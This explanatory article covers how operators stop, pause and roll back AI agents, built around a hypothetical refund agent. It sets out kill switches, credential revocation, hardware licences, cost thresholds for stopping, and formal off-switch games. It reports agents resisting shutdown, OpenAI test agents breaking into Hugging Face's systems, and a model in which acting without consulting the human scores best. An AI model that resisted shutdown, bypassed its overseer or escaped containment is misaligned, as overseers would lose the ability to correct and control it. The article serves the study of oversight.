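# Stopping and Rolling Back AI Agents Without Fully Understanding Them

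## What it means to stop, override or roll back an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop and allows to take actions, whereas a chatbot only produces text. Companies use agents to write and run code, search the web, answer customers and move money. An operator can keep control of an agent by understanding each of its decisions, or by being able to stop it and reverse what it has done. The second approach is less demanding, at least in theory, just as a bank clerk can freeze an account without knowing why money is leaving it. How much less demanding depends on what stopping and reversing involve when an agent acts through several companies' computers at once.

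### The agent, the harness and the tool call

The model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces text. Some of that output consists of tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format, for instance to send a given email to a given address. A second program, the harness, carries out each tool call with the accounts and permissions it holds and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next call.

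This split lets an operator intervene at the harness. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law has dealt with halting dangerous systems, points out that text in which a model resists its own shutdown has no effect until the harness executes it. The harness is conventional software, so an operator can revoke a password, close an account or cut a connection whatever the model outputs.

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles refunds. For each refund, the agent makes five tool calls: it reads the customer's message, looks up the order, tells the payment provider to send the money, records the refund in the order database and emails the customer. Then it starts paying refunds for goods that nobody returned. The shop's manager could respond in several different ways, most of which people would call "stopping it".

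A halt ends the run so that no further action from it takes effect. If the program has exited but a refund is still waiting in the payment provider's queue, the run has not yet been halted. That refund is an in-flight action, one that the agent had already started or handed to another system when the order to halt came. A pause suspends the run and keeps its place so that the agent can resume. An override replaces or blocks one of the agent's decisions, such as a refund to one customer, and leaves the agent running. An approval gate allows for an override in advance by making the agent wait for a human yes or no before certain actions, such as any refund above $200.

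Rollback and compensation deal with what has already happened. The manager rolls back the order database by restoring the copy that the system saved at noon. Restoring the database does not recover the payments, though. For those she needs compensation, a new action that offsets one she cannot erase, such as charging back the refund. Compensation works poorly for some actions, such as sending the email.

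Deleting an agent is different from stopping, overriding or rolling it back, and it is risky. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme that gives every agent one of four states (registered, active, suspended or retired) to distinguish withdrawing an agent's authority from deleting it. A suspended agent can come back and a retired one cannot, but the audit records of both survive. Deleting the refund agent may also delete the best list of whom to charge back.

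### Where a stop can act

According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, strong AI systems can't be shut down by unplugging one machine because they run across many computers. The harness and the model usually run on different firms' servers, and the payment provider is a third firm. What keeps running depends on where the shop, or someone else, intervenes.

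| Place | Who usually controls it | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness | The shop or its cloud host | New tool calls from this run | Work already handed to other systems; copies of the program that someone starts elsewhere |
| Credentials and tools | The shop and the service behind each tool | New calls that need the revoked key | Work the service has already accepted; other keys and other tools |
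| The network | The shop or its cloud host | Traffic across the cut | Actions inside the cut; everything that left earlier |
| The servers that run the model | The model's provider | New output from the model | The harness, with the tool calls it has already received |
| The chips | Under current proposals, a chip maker or regulator | Computing on the chip, once its permission runs out | Effects anywhere else |

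Killing an agent's harness can fail to stop actions the agent has already set in motion. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) constructs a case in which a controller receives a reply that the cancellation succeeded, revokes the agent's access token and sees the local process exit. But a queue had accepted a message before any of this happened, and a remote worker can still turn that message into an action. The controller's observations show only that one endpoint accepted or attempted the cancellation, one token no longer works and one process has ended. Zhu and Wang propose a barrier at the service that performs the action, in this case the payment provider, and would require every service involved to account for the work it still holds. If a service offers no way to check, their protocol returns "indeterminate", and it never counts a timeout as success.

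Revoking credentials has a wider effect than killing the program, because it works on every copy of the agent that uses the same key. But if the refund agent loses its payment key, the harness may retry or use another tool, and the shop may unexpectedly start issuing store credit. Long-running agents also start sub-agents and give them their own keys. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a contractual "kill switch", says revocation should invalidate every credential that descends from the revoked one, including those held by sub-agents. Zhu and Wang warn that ordinary token revocation does not guarantee this. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire after a set time, so that an agent loses its access even if nobody remembers to stop it. According to Axios, the "Agent Kill Switch" from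 Salesforce's MuleSoft lets the operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials.

Cutting off network access works better for some agents than others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes perimeters that separate an entire computing cluster from the internet while models train inside it. The refund agent, however, has to reach the payment provider to do its job. The shop can limit the agent's connections to a short list of addresses, but the list must include the payment provider, the connection that the harm goes through.

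Stopping an agent at the model's servers tends to affect more than the intended target. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so, Perez recounts, it withdrew both models from everyone. Cutting the electricity is even cruder. It can corrupt the logs, and it does not undo anything the agent has already done elsewhere.

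Off-switches inside AI chips are still a proposal, commonly based on a licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the licence as a cryptographic key that acts as a temporary password for a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains a new key. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building the licence check into thousands of small circuits on each chip. Each circuit keeps a counter that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls by one with each operation. At zero, the circuit blocks the piece of essential logic it controls, such as addition. To prevent reuse of old licences, the circuit first generates a random number, and the licence works only for that number.

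Petrie chose a dead man's switch, which stops the machine unless somebody keeps renewing permission, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. An attacker would have to disable most of the switch's circuits without damaging the chip, and he estimates that 10,000 of them would take up about half a percent of an Nvidia H100. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection does not shut out legitimate users, but this means a chip could keep running for days after renewals stop. That may be good enough against the theft or diversion of thousands of chips, but it would not help the manager of the refund shop.

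Hardware off-switches aren't close to ready either. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) judged that existing chips could perhaps support a firmware version within a year, with weaker protection against physical attack. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still classes hardware off-switches as largely theoretical. It adds that cloud providers can already suspend a customer's account, but this doesn't affect machines on a company's own premises.

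### How many actions land before the stop

The damage an operator must later repair depends on the delay between the start of the trouble and the moment the stop takes effect:

actions landed = action rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect)

Suppose the refund agent makes 30 tool calls a minute. Someone notices the problem after 2 minutes, the manager takes 5 minutes to decide, and the stop takes 10 seconds to reach every part of the system. During that delay of about 7.17 minutes, the agent makes about 215 calls. If each refund takes five calls, about 43 of them are payments. The rest are look-ups, database entries and emails, many of them harmless in themselves.

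Of the 215, the decision accounts for 150, detection for 60 and the stop mechanism for 5, so a faster switch would help this shop very little. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports NVIDIA's claim that its Sentry hardware, which monitors agents from outside the machine they run on, can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. That would remove almost all of the delay for an escaping agent. But the refund agent stays within its boundary and spends the shop's money with the shop's own keys, so someone still has to notice the problem and decide what to do.

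Decision times in practice can be longer than 5 minutes. According to Axios, OpenAI's responders must pause an agent's activity after an alarm unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This rule usefully makes a pause the default when responders can't decide, but if they took the full 30 minutes, the refund agent would complete about 965 actions. OpenAI says that it is working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the wait for a human decision. The refund agent would then complete about 65 actions, but every false alarm would stop legitimate work. The shop could also cap the agent at 5 calls a minute, which would reduce the original 215 actions to about 36 but slow every legitimate refund.

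The formula assumes a steady rate and a single agent, and it leaves out in-flight actions that land after the stop has taken effect.

### When the stop itself does harm

Engineers of older machinery learned that an abrupt stop can injure people. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop removes the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then removes the power. A category 2 stop also brings it to rest under control but leaves the power on.

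The refund agent has rough equivalents of these three categories. In a category 0 stop, the manager kills the program at once. If this happens between the payment and the database entry, the money has gone but the order still shows an unpaid refund, which the next clerk may pay again. In a category 1 stop, the harness accepts no new messages, finishes the current refund and then has its keys revoked. At six refunds a minute, this takes about ten seconds. A category 2 stop does the same but leaves the keys and the agent's memory in place, so the agent is only paused. Category 1 and 2 stops rely on the harness working as designed. If an intruder controls the harness, or the next payment is very large, a category 0 stop is the better choice.

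Perez sorts stops by the kind of system they act on. His simplest type is the escalator, where any bystander can see the hazard and press the button. But an emergency stop can throw riders off their feet, so operators use a gentler "glide stop" for ordinary halts. A process plant is harder to stop because the running process holds heat, pressure and reactive material in check, and trained staff must shut it down in a fixed order. Stopping a train is difficult because it is part of a network, and the stop changes what the trains behind it can safely do. On current trains, pulling the passenger alarm between stations therefore alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform.

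A careless shutdown can cause a disaster, as one did at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. A crew had parked an oil train on a slope above the town, with too few hand brakes set to hold it without the air brakes. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters followed railway instructions by cutting the fuel and switching off the electrical breakers, which left no engine running to supply the air brakes. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Although the locomotive was off, the train was not in a safe state, meaning one in which a system can stay stopped without causing further harm. The EU's AI Act requires that certain AI systems be able to halt "in a safe state" but, Perez observes, does not define the term.

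Perez's fourth type, distributed AI agents, combines these difficulties. Stopping one may require the right order, as in a plant, and coordination between parties, as on a railway, while no single party can stop every component. Other services may also depend on the agent and fail when it stops. Perez adds that a capable agent, unlike a train or a chemical plant, may act to defeat the stop, though he grants that experiments so far show only that this behaviour is possible, not that it is common.

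### Why operators give up following each step

Step-by-step understanding means knowing what the agent did at each step and why. A patient clerk could manage this for the refund agent on a quiet morning, but the agent's speed is one reason the clerk could not keep it up. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, reports the company's own example of a job search that takes 2 minutes 51 seconds with its GPT-6 Astra model and 5 hours without it. A supervisor who checks every step at human pace loses much of the time the agent was meant to save.

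Agents are harder to oversee when many of them work in parallel and generate a large volume of activity. In July 2026 OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to the investigation that Perez cites. At ten seconds a message, one person would need about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read them. According to TVN24's *Modele AI coraz trudniej monitorować*, a researcher who analysed the incident concluded that agents carry out too many operations for people to follow live without the help of other AI systems.

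Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which has given operators a quick way to learn why an agent acts as it does. That text is becoming a less dependable guide. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor this way than its predecessor.

The harness can still log every tool call, so once the refund agent has stopped, someone at the shop can review the afternoon's 43 payments in about an hour. The log will show what the agent paid and to whom, but it may never show why. Nobody will have read the log when the manager has to decide whether to press the stop button.

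## How much an operator must understand to use a stop well

The manager of the refund shop can press the stop button without knowing why the agent is paying people who returned nothing. People who study oversight disagree about whether this counts as control. Some say it does, because an operator who can halt an agent and undo its work can tolerate decisions she doesn't understand. Others say a stop button doesn't give real control if nobody knows when to press it.

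Both sides agree that the operator must know something, but they disagree about what. What she needs to know depends largely on how much is lost by stopping the agent and how much of the damage she can undo.

### Power without information

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, made the case for understanding machines long before AI agents existed. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was answering a common belief that people can always interfere with a machine they have made. He accepted that people may be able to understand any such machine eventually, but the machine can finish its task long before they do, when it is too late for their criticism to prevent anything. He was thinking partly of checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training.

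Wiener argued that the power to change a machine's course is not enough, because an operator with a working switch may not know when to use it until it is too late. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but send back no signal about the body's position, so he cannot stand up. In another of Wiener's examples, the owner of an automated bottle factory goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

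But that owner did not need to know how the machine planned its production. He could have learned enough from a weekly count of unsold bottles. Similarly, if the refund manager compares the refunds paid with the parcels that reach the warehouse, she will see the trouble even if she doesn't know why the model caused it. The bottle factory is a good argument for watching an agent's effects, which is much easier than following its decisions.

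Wiener also limited his gravest warning to machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene in time. People who use such a machine, he wrote, had better be sure that they have given it the purpose they really want. The warning applies less to an operator who can slow an agent down or reverse what it did. The refund shop can recover some of its payments but none of its emails, so the warning still applies to part of what its agent does.

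### What an overseer needs to know

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define the necessary mix of power and information more exactly. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
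- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including the risk and an action that would reduce it.
- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

A stop button that doesn't work, which Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", gives the operator no causal power. She lacks self-control if the job is so dull that she can't keep her mind on it. Her intentions may no longer fit the role if, say, the shop pays her a bonus for fast refunds. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to designing overseers' jobs, suggests that motivating work can encourage good intentions, but says designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

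The relevant condition is epistemic access, which Sterz and colleagues say can include knowing what the system is doing, what state it is in, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The overseer can be unsure or even ignorant about parts of this, they add, as long as she knows enough to achieve her aims. In their example, a supervisor sees that a factory robot is about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. They count this as effective oversight. The supervisor may have no idea why the arm is moving, but she knows that a person is in its way and that the button stops it.

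The robot is an easy case because anyone can see the danger and stopping the arm is almost certainly better than letting it continue. The refund agent is a harder case because a wrongful refund looks much like a proper one in the payment log, and a badly timed stop can leave the shop paying a customer twice. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree that varies with the setting, and do not say how much is enough.

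On one account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. By that standard, a shop that gives a clerk a stop button but no information about the agent's effects cannot fairly blame the clerk for not pressing it. People in the clerk's position may agree. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. The study measured how people perceived their role, not how much they would have needed to know to prevent the crash.

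*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, though the word "oversight" often covers both. Control means operational measures that prevent failures before or while a system runs, such as a spending limit or a shutdown procedure. Oversight means governance and after-the-fact review, which detect failures, repair them or give people reasons to avoid the next one. An anomaly detector, which raises an alarm when behaviour departs too far from normal, counts as oversight under these definitions, and it can help prevent harm only if someone then uses a control. The refund shop therefore needs both a detector and a stop button, since a better button would not improve detection.

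Manheim and Homewood call the ability to detect failures the indispensable condition of all oversight. They value understanding largely because it helps people detect failures, but an instrument can sometimes detect them better. A speedometer, for example, measures a driver's speed more accurately than her own senses do. They consider live human review meaningless when a language model changes code in a complex system, because often even the system's developers cannot foresee the effects, but they accept that automated tests can check the result.

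Manheim and Homewood also accept that some systems need no live supervision because people can fix errors afterwards at an acceptable cost. Banks, for example, detect some fraud only after a payment has gone through, and then reverse the payment. This is close to the view that operators who can undo a system's errors don't need to understand the system, but Manheim and Homewood add that someone must still detect the error soon enough to reverse it. They also consider after-the-fact methods insufficient to prevent a loss of control over AI systems, especially where an accident could kill people.

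### When to stop on an alarm nobody can explain

Suppose the shop's detector raises an alarm showing only that this afternoon's refunds don't fit the usual pattern. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the manager's task as signal detection, in which she collects cues until she has enough evidence to intervene. The paper notes that the losses from errors and interventions affect this judgement, but it gives no formula for when she should act. She can work that out by comparing expected losses.

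Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, H the further loss that stopping would avert if it is, and S the cost of stopping. If the manager lets the agent run, she can expect to lose p × H. If she stops it, she pays S whether or not the alarm was real. She should therefore stop the agent when

p × H > S, which is the same as p > S / H

Suppose H is $100,000. The agent pays out six refunds a minute at an average of $100 each, or $36,000 an hour, so the shop would lose H in a little under three hours if every refund were wrongful. On a quiet day, the staff can handle refunds by hand and a stop costs the shop $2,000. The threshold is then 2%, so the manager should stop the agent even if 19 out of 20 such alarms are false. If the shop has connected its checkout to the agent, a stop in the week before Christmas also stops sales and costs $80,000, which raises the threshold to 80%.

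| Situation | Cost of stopping (S) | Further loss averted (H) | Stop if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short pause on a quiet day | $500 | $100,000 | 0.5% |
| Full halt on a quiet day | $2,000 | $100,000 | 2% |
| Full halt, but the shop can recover 90% of the money | $2,000 | $10,000 | 20% |
| Full halt when the checkout depends on the agent | $80,000 | $100,000 | 80% |

H excludes money already gone, refunds in flight that the stop won't catch, and anything the shop can recover later. S includes any harm the stop causes, such as duplicate payments. Being able to undo things can therefore be a reason for or against stopping. If the shop can reverse the agent's work, H is smaller, and the manager can reasonably let the agent keep running after a weak alarm. But she should stop it sooner if she can resume the run where it left off, because that makes S smaller.

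The rule sets the threshold for stopping too high, because it counts S in full even when the alarm is real. In that case, the shop would probably have to stop the agent eventually, so stopping it now adds little cost. If S counts only for false alarms, the manager should compare p × H with (1 − p) × S, which gives a threshold of S / (S + H). The threshold stays at about 2% on the quiet day but falls from 80% to about 44% before Christmas. Both versions also assume that the shop can absorb the loss. If losing $100,000 would bankrupt it, the manager should stop at a lower probability than either formula gives.

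### How a cheap pause lowers the understanding needed

The manager only needs to know whether p is above or below the threshold. Suppose she can estimate only that the alarm has between a 5% and a 90% chance of being real. On a quiet day, even this very rough estimate is enough, because the whole range lies above the 2% threshold. Before Christmas, the same estimate leaves her unable to decide. She would have to find out what the agent has been doing and why, which is the work the shop hoped to avoid by relying on a stop button.

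A pause that costs $500 lowers the threshold to 0.5%, so the manager needs to know little more than that the detector isn't almost always wrong. She can investigate during the pause, while the agent does no further damage. An hour spent comparing refunds with warehouse deliveries may move p close to 0 or 1, and she can then decide whether to halt the agent for longer.

If the refund shop copied OpenAI's 30-minute limit for checking an alarm before a pause, it could lose $18,000 while checking, so the manager should pause first and investigate afterwards. A company whose pauses are expensive might sensibly check first.

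Pauses are cheap only when they are short and fairly rare, though. If the detector goes off ten times a day and each pause costs $500, the shop will spend about $1.8 million a year on pauses. That could still be worthwhile if enough of the alarms were real. But if real trouble is rare, a detector that goes off so often will probably have a p well under 0.5%, and the manager would do better to fix it than to pause at every alarm.

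### Where understanding comes back

Even on a quiet day, the manager has to judge whether p is above the threshold. That depends on how good the detector is, how common real trouble is, and things the detector may have no data about. For example, refunds jump every January and whenever a manufacturer recalls a faulty kettle. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between having the relevant information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. A manager who has never heard of the recall will fail at interpretation because she lacks knowledge of the business, which nobody could get from the model's reasoning.

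To estimate H, the manager needs to know what the agent can reach. If its key also lets it change suppliers' bank details, a manager who thinks only about refunds will estimate H far too low. A limit can replace much of this knowledge. If the payment provider blocks the agent's key from paying out more than $5,000 a day, the shop cannot lose more than that through refunds in a day, whatever the agent's reasons. The limit also protects the shop before anyone notices a problem, which a stop button cannot do.

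Someone must also know what state to leave the system in. Whoever designs the stop has to understand the order of the agent's steps, but the manager using it doesn't if it finishes the current refund before halting. Rollback is harder to design in advance because the right state to restore depends on which part failed. Operators have made failures worse by rolling back the wrong part.

Restarting the agent usually takes the most understanding. An unexplained alarm can justify a pause, but if nothing has changed when the agent resumes, it is as likely to misbehave as it was before. Unpaid refunds also pile up while the agent is paused, and a pause that cost $500 in its first hour may cost as much as a full halt by the end of the day. The manager could find the cause and fix it. She could also restart the agent with a much lower spending limit and an approval gate for anything above $50, which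 would reduce H without requiring her to find the cause, but the shop would lose some of the speed it bought the agent for.

The manager can leave diagnosing the fault to someone else. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects or halts individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers study many outputs together and redesign or retrain the system. A manager who understands very little can use a pause well if she can reach a developer who understands more and can find the fault before the pause becomes expensive. A small shop that rents its agent from another company may not have access to a developer who can do this.

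### Triggers and safe states fixed in advance

Kill switches and rollbacks may require understanding that operators of agents don't have. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that a kill switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, so somebody must anticipate and specify those events beforehand. They write that this will often be impossible for an agent that works by itself in unfamiliar situations. Rollback, similarly, needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, and an agent that takes irreversible actions may leave no such state. They argue that the EU's AI Act naively assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and halt or reverse it.

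The point about triggers applies to automatic switches that work from a list of forbidden events. It applies less to a person with a button, who can react to events that aren't on the list, or to an anomaly detector, whose designers describe normal behaviour and need not foresee every way the agent might depart from it.

But the description of normal behaviour can be wrong. If the refund agent has wrongly paid one claim in twenty since its first day, the detector will treat those payments as normal. An agent in a new situation will also look abnormal, even when it is behaving well. False alarms will therefore be most common in the unfamiliar work that Gardhouse and colleagues have in mind, which lowers p. This is tolerable if a pause disrupts little, but their objection largely stands if each stop is very disruptive.

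Stopping an agent safely doesn't always require an earlier state to return to. After a controlled stop, a shop's refund agent can stay off indefinitely without further harm, and the shop can try to charge back the wrongful payments, which no rollback would recover.

This doesn't help with an action that nobody can reverse or offset, such as an email that sends one customer's address and order history to another. By the time an alarm goes off, it is too late to prevent the harm from that email by stopping the agent. The shop could require approval for such emails, but the approver would have to judge whether each one should be sent. Gardhouse and colleagues are therefore right that, for irreversible actions, stopping and undoing are no substitute for understanding. Operators can reduce the problem by giving agents fewer irreversible actions to take.

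### Whether oversight becomes empty

A more general objection is that people who rely on AI systems gradually lose the understanding they need for any intervention. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that oversight requires a minimum level of understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. Below it, a person may still approve an AI system's work but can no longer govern it, a condition they call "empty oversight". To meet the threshold, an overseer must be able to check an output beyond whether it sounds plausible, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when a task should stop or go to someone else. Strength in one of these capacities cannot make up for the loss of another.

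Lin and colleagues think these capacities fade because people no longer exercise them in their work. When a system delivers a finished result, its users skip the intermediate steps at which they would once have tested an assumption or noticed missing evidence. Nothing seems wrong while the results are good, but when an anomaly occurs, users must work out which assumption failed, with skills they haven't practised. A more reliable system could make this worse, in their view, because rare failures give people fewer chances to learn. They conclude that a vigilant person who notices a problem but cannot reconstruct what happened may still be unable to regain control.

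Lin and colleagues argue that human understanding falls as people delegate more, until it crosses a line and oversight collapses. They illustrate this with a schematic diagram, but report no experiment that locates the line or shows that oversight fails suddenly there. Sterz and colleagues, by contrast, describe the effectiveness of oversight as a continuum. Lin and colleagues do propose tests, such as having software engineers diagnose deliberately inserted bugs without AI help, and they leave it to future empirical research to find which capacities decline.

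Their argument is also stronger for some interventions than for others. Their claim that nobody can meaningfully override a plan they no longer understand is plausible when overriding the plan means replacing it with a better one. But to halt the refund agent, the manager mainly needs the third capacity, recognising that the task should not go on. She, or someone she can call, needs the other two to repair the damage and restart the agent. How much she must understand to halt it depends on S and H, so the same manager may understand enough for a quiet day but far too little for the week before Christmas.

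Lin and colleagues make a stronger case about slow decline, because it can make stopping more expensive. A halt costs the shop only $2,000 on a quiet day because the staff can handle refunds by hand. If nobody remembers how after two years with the agent, a halt might cost $20,000, and the threshold for stopping would rise from 2% to 20%. An alarm with a 10% chance of being real would then no longer justify stopping the agent. The shop could keep the cost down by switching the agent off for a day every few months and having the staff process refunds by hand. Lin and colleagues recommend similar drills without AI assistance.

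## Formal models of whether an agent accepts being switched off

So far, the agent has stopped when the refund manager pressed the stop button. But an agent that chooses actions by how well they serve a goal may have a reason to keep the button from working. Researchers have built mathematical models of when such an agent would accept being stopped. They call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction, including being switched off.

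### Why a goal can be a reason to avoid a halt

Suppose the refund agent's goal is to clear the queue of claims, and 40 claims remain when the manager is about to switch it off. If she does, those claims stay open. An agent that ranks its options by how many claims it will clear therefore ranks continuing above halting, even though nobody programmed it to preserve itself. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized the point as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, because an agent can seldom achieve one after it has stopped.

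In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) finds gaps in this argument. An agent can have several goals, and one may be to respect what people want. Continuing to run helps the refund agent clear claims, but whether it best serves all the agent's goals together depends on how much weight each goal has, which the argument leaves open. Thorstad adds that a catastrophe would defeat many of an agent's own goals, so the argument needs further premises before it applies to the cases that worry people most. The argument gives designers a reason to check an agent's incentives, but it is far from showing that every agent will resist being switched off.

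In the models below, "the agent prefers A to B" means only that the agent gives A a higher utility, which is a number that ranks outcomes. The agent picks the option with the highest average utility, given the probabilities it uses.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which an agent would have a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game between a human and an agent, the agent moves first. It can take a planned action without consulting the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the agent off. Both players receive the same payoff, which is the action's value to the human, U, if the action goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. The human knows U, while the agent knows only how probable each possible value is.

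| Agent's choice | Payoff if the human would allow the action | Payoff if the human would switch the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. An agent that waits therefore keeps the good outcomes and gets 0 instead of the bad ones. An agent that acts at once gets both the good and the bad, and one that switches itself off always gets 0. Waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result about information: a person cannot expect to lose by learning something before choosing, if getting the information has no downside. In their game, the agent learns about U from whether the human presses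 the switch.

Suppose the refund agent is about to pay a large claim. The payment is worth +10 to the shop if the claim is genuine and −10 if it is fraudulent, and the agent estimates a 0.6 probability that the claim is genuine.

- Paying at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Waiting for a manager who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.
- Waiting for a manager who is right with probability q is worth 0.6 × q × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 10 = 10q − 4.

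If the manager is right 90% of the time, waiting is worth 5, compared with 2 for paying at once. If she is right half the time, waiting is worth only 1, and the agent does better to bypass her. Waiting is at least as good as paying at once only if q is at least 0.6. The agent would also be right 60% of the time if it paid every such claim, so the manager has to be right at least as often as the agent's own best guess. When the stakes are equal on both sides, as here, an agent that is 95% sure will wait only for a manager who is right at least 95% of the time.

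The less an operator understands of an agent's work, therefore, the less reason this kind of agent has to defer to her. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace understanding with a stop button. A manager can sensibly halt the refund agent on an alarm that is probably false, because a pause loses the shop little money and a real fault could lose it much more. But an agent that is confident the alarm is false considers only the loss from the pause. Carrying on saves the shop some money if the agent is right, but an overconfident agent will also carry on when the fault is real and the stop is needed.

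Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible, they write, for the car to offer the toddler an off switch. They go on to model a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. If the agent's beliefs about U follow a bell curve, its incentive to wait comes to

(variance of the agent's belief) × (human's responsiveness) − |expected U| × (chance of a correction)

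Responsiveness measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises. A correction is a human decision that goes against the agent's best guess. The term after the minus sign is what the agent would lose if the switch went off at random. When the agent is certain, the variance is zero and only the loss remains, so the agent waits only for a human who never makes a mistake.

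Making an agent very unsure of what people want leaves it unable to tell which actions are worth proposing. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss in usefulness grew when the agent had more actions to choose from.

### What the result depends on

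The agent in the off-switch game wants exactly what the human wants, makes a single decision and loses nothing by asking the human first. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) examines what happens when asking reduces the payoff. An agent that is certain of the human's preferences then never asks, even if the human's judgment is perfect. An uncertain agent asks only if it expects the answer to add more than asking takes away. In the refund example, a perfect manager adds 4 to the value of the payment and a manager who is right 70% of the time adds 1, so if asking took away 2, only the perfect manager would be worth asking. For an agent that handles six refunds a minute, many questions would not be worth asking.

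Benavoli and colleagues also tested the role of uncertainty in 1,000 simulations. In each, an agent learned a person's tastes from 30 error-prone choices. An agent that kept only its best estimate of those tastes never deferred. Three others, which kept an approximate range of possibilities, deferred in some cases and often behaved similarly to one another. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that an agent must represent its own uncertainty to stay under the supervision of people who make mistakes.

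Some of people's apparent mistakes come from the way developers collect data. To train a language model, developers commonly show a person two answers and make her pick one. Suppose she wants to please a shop's customers and protect its money, but each answer helps with one aim and hurts the other. She may pick differently on different days without being irrational. According to Benavoli and colleagues, an agent that is certain of her preferences will conclude that she is an unreliable judge and avoid her supervision. They propose letting her answer that neither option is better.

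Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of their game, which is that the agent can learn about U only from the human's decision. An agent with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that deference therefore depends on how the agent gets information as well as on how well calibrated it is. This matters for the refund agent, which can look up delivery records faster than the manager can.

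Programmers can also get the agent's beliefs or goals wrong, which is when they are most likely to need to stop it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) objects to a shutdown button that works only if the rest of the design has no critical errors. It recommends a shutdown module whose code is small and simple enough for engineers to verify, and which would stop the system even if they had made large mistakes elsewhere. The harness is a natural place for such a module.

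### When the human and the agent know different things

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and shows that an agent may then do best by acting without giving the human a chance to switch it off, even if the human is perfectly rational and shares its aims.

In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and only the agent knows whether its code for the job is legacy or modern. The four combinations of version and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

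| Her system | Payoff from running legacy code | Payoff from running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, she has to answer without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. On version 1.0 the average payoff from running the code is −1, so she refuses, and on version 2.0 it is +2, so she agrees. Over all four cases, their average payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. They do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which gives an average of (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Under this plan, she can also infer that the code is modern whenever the agent asks.

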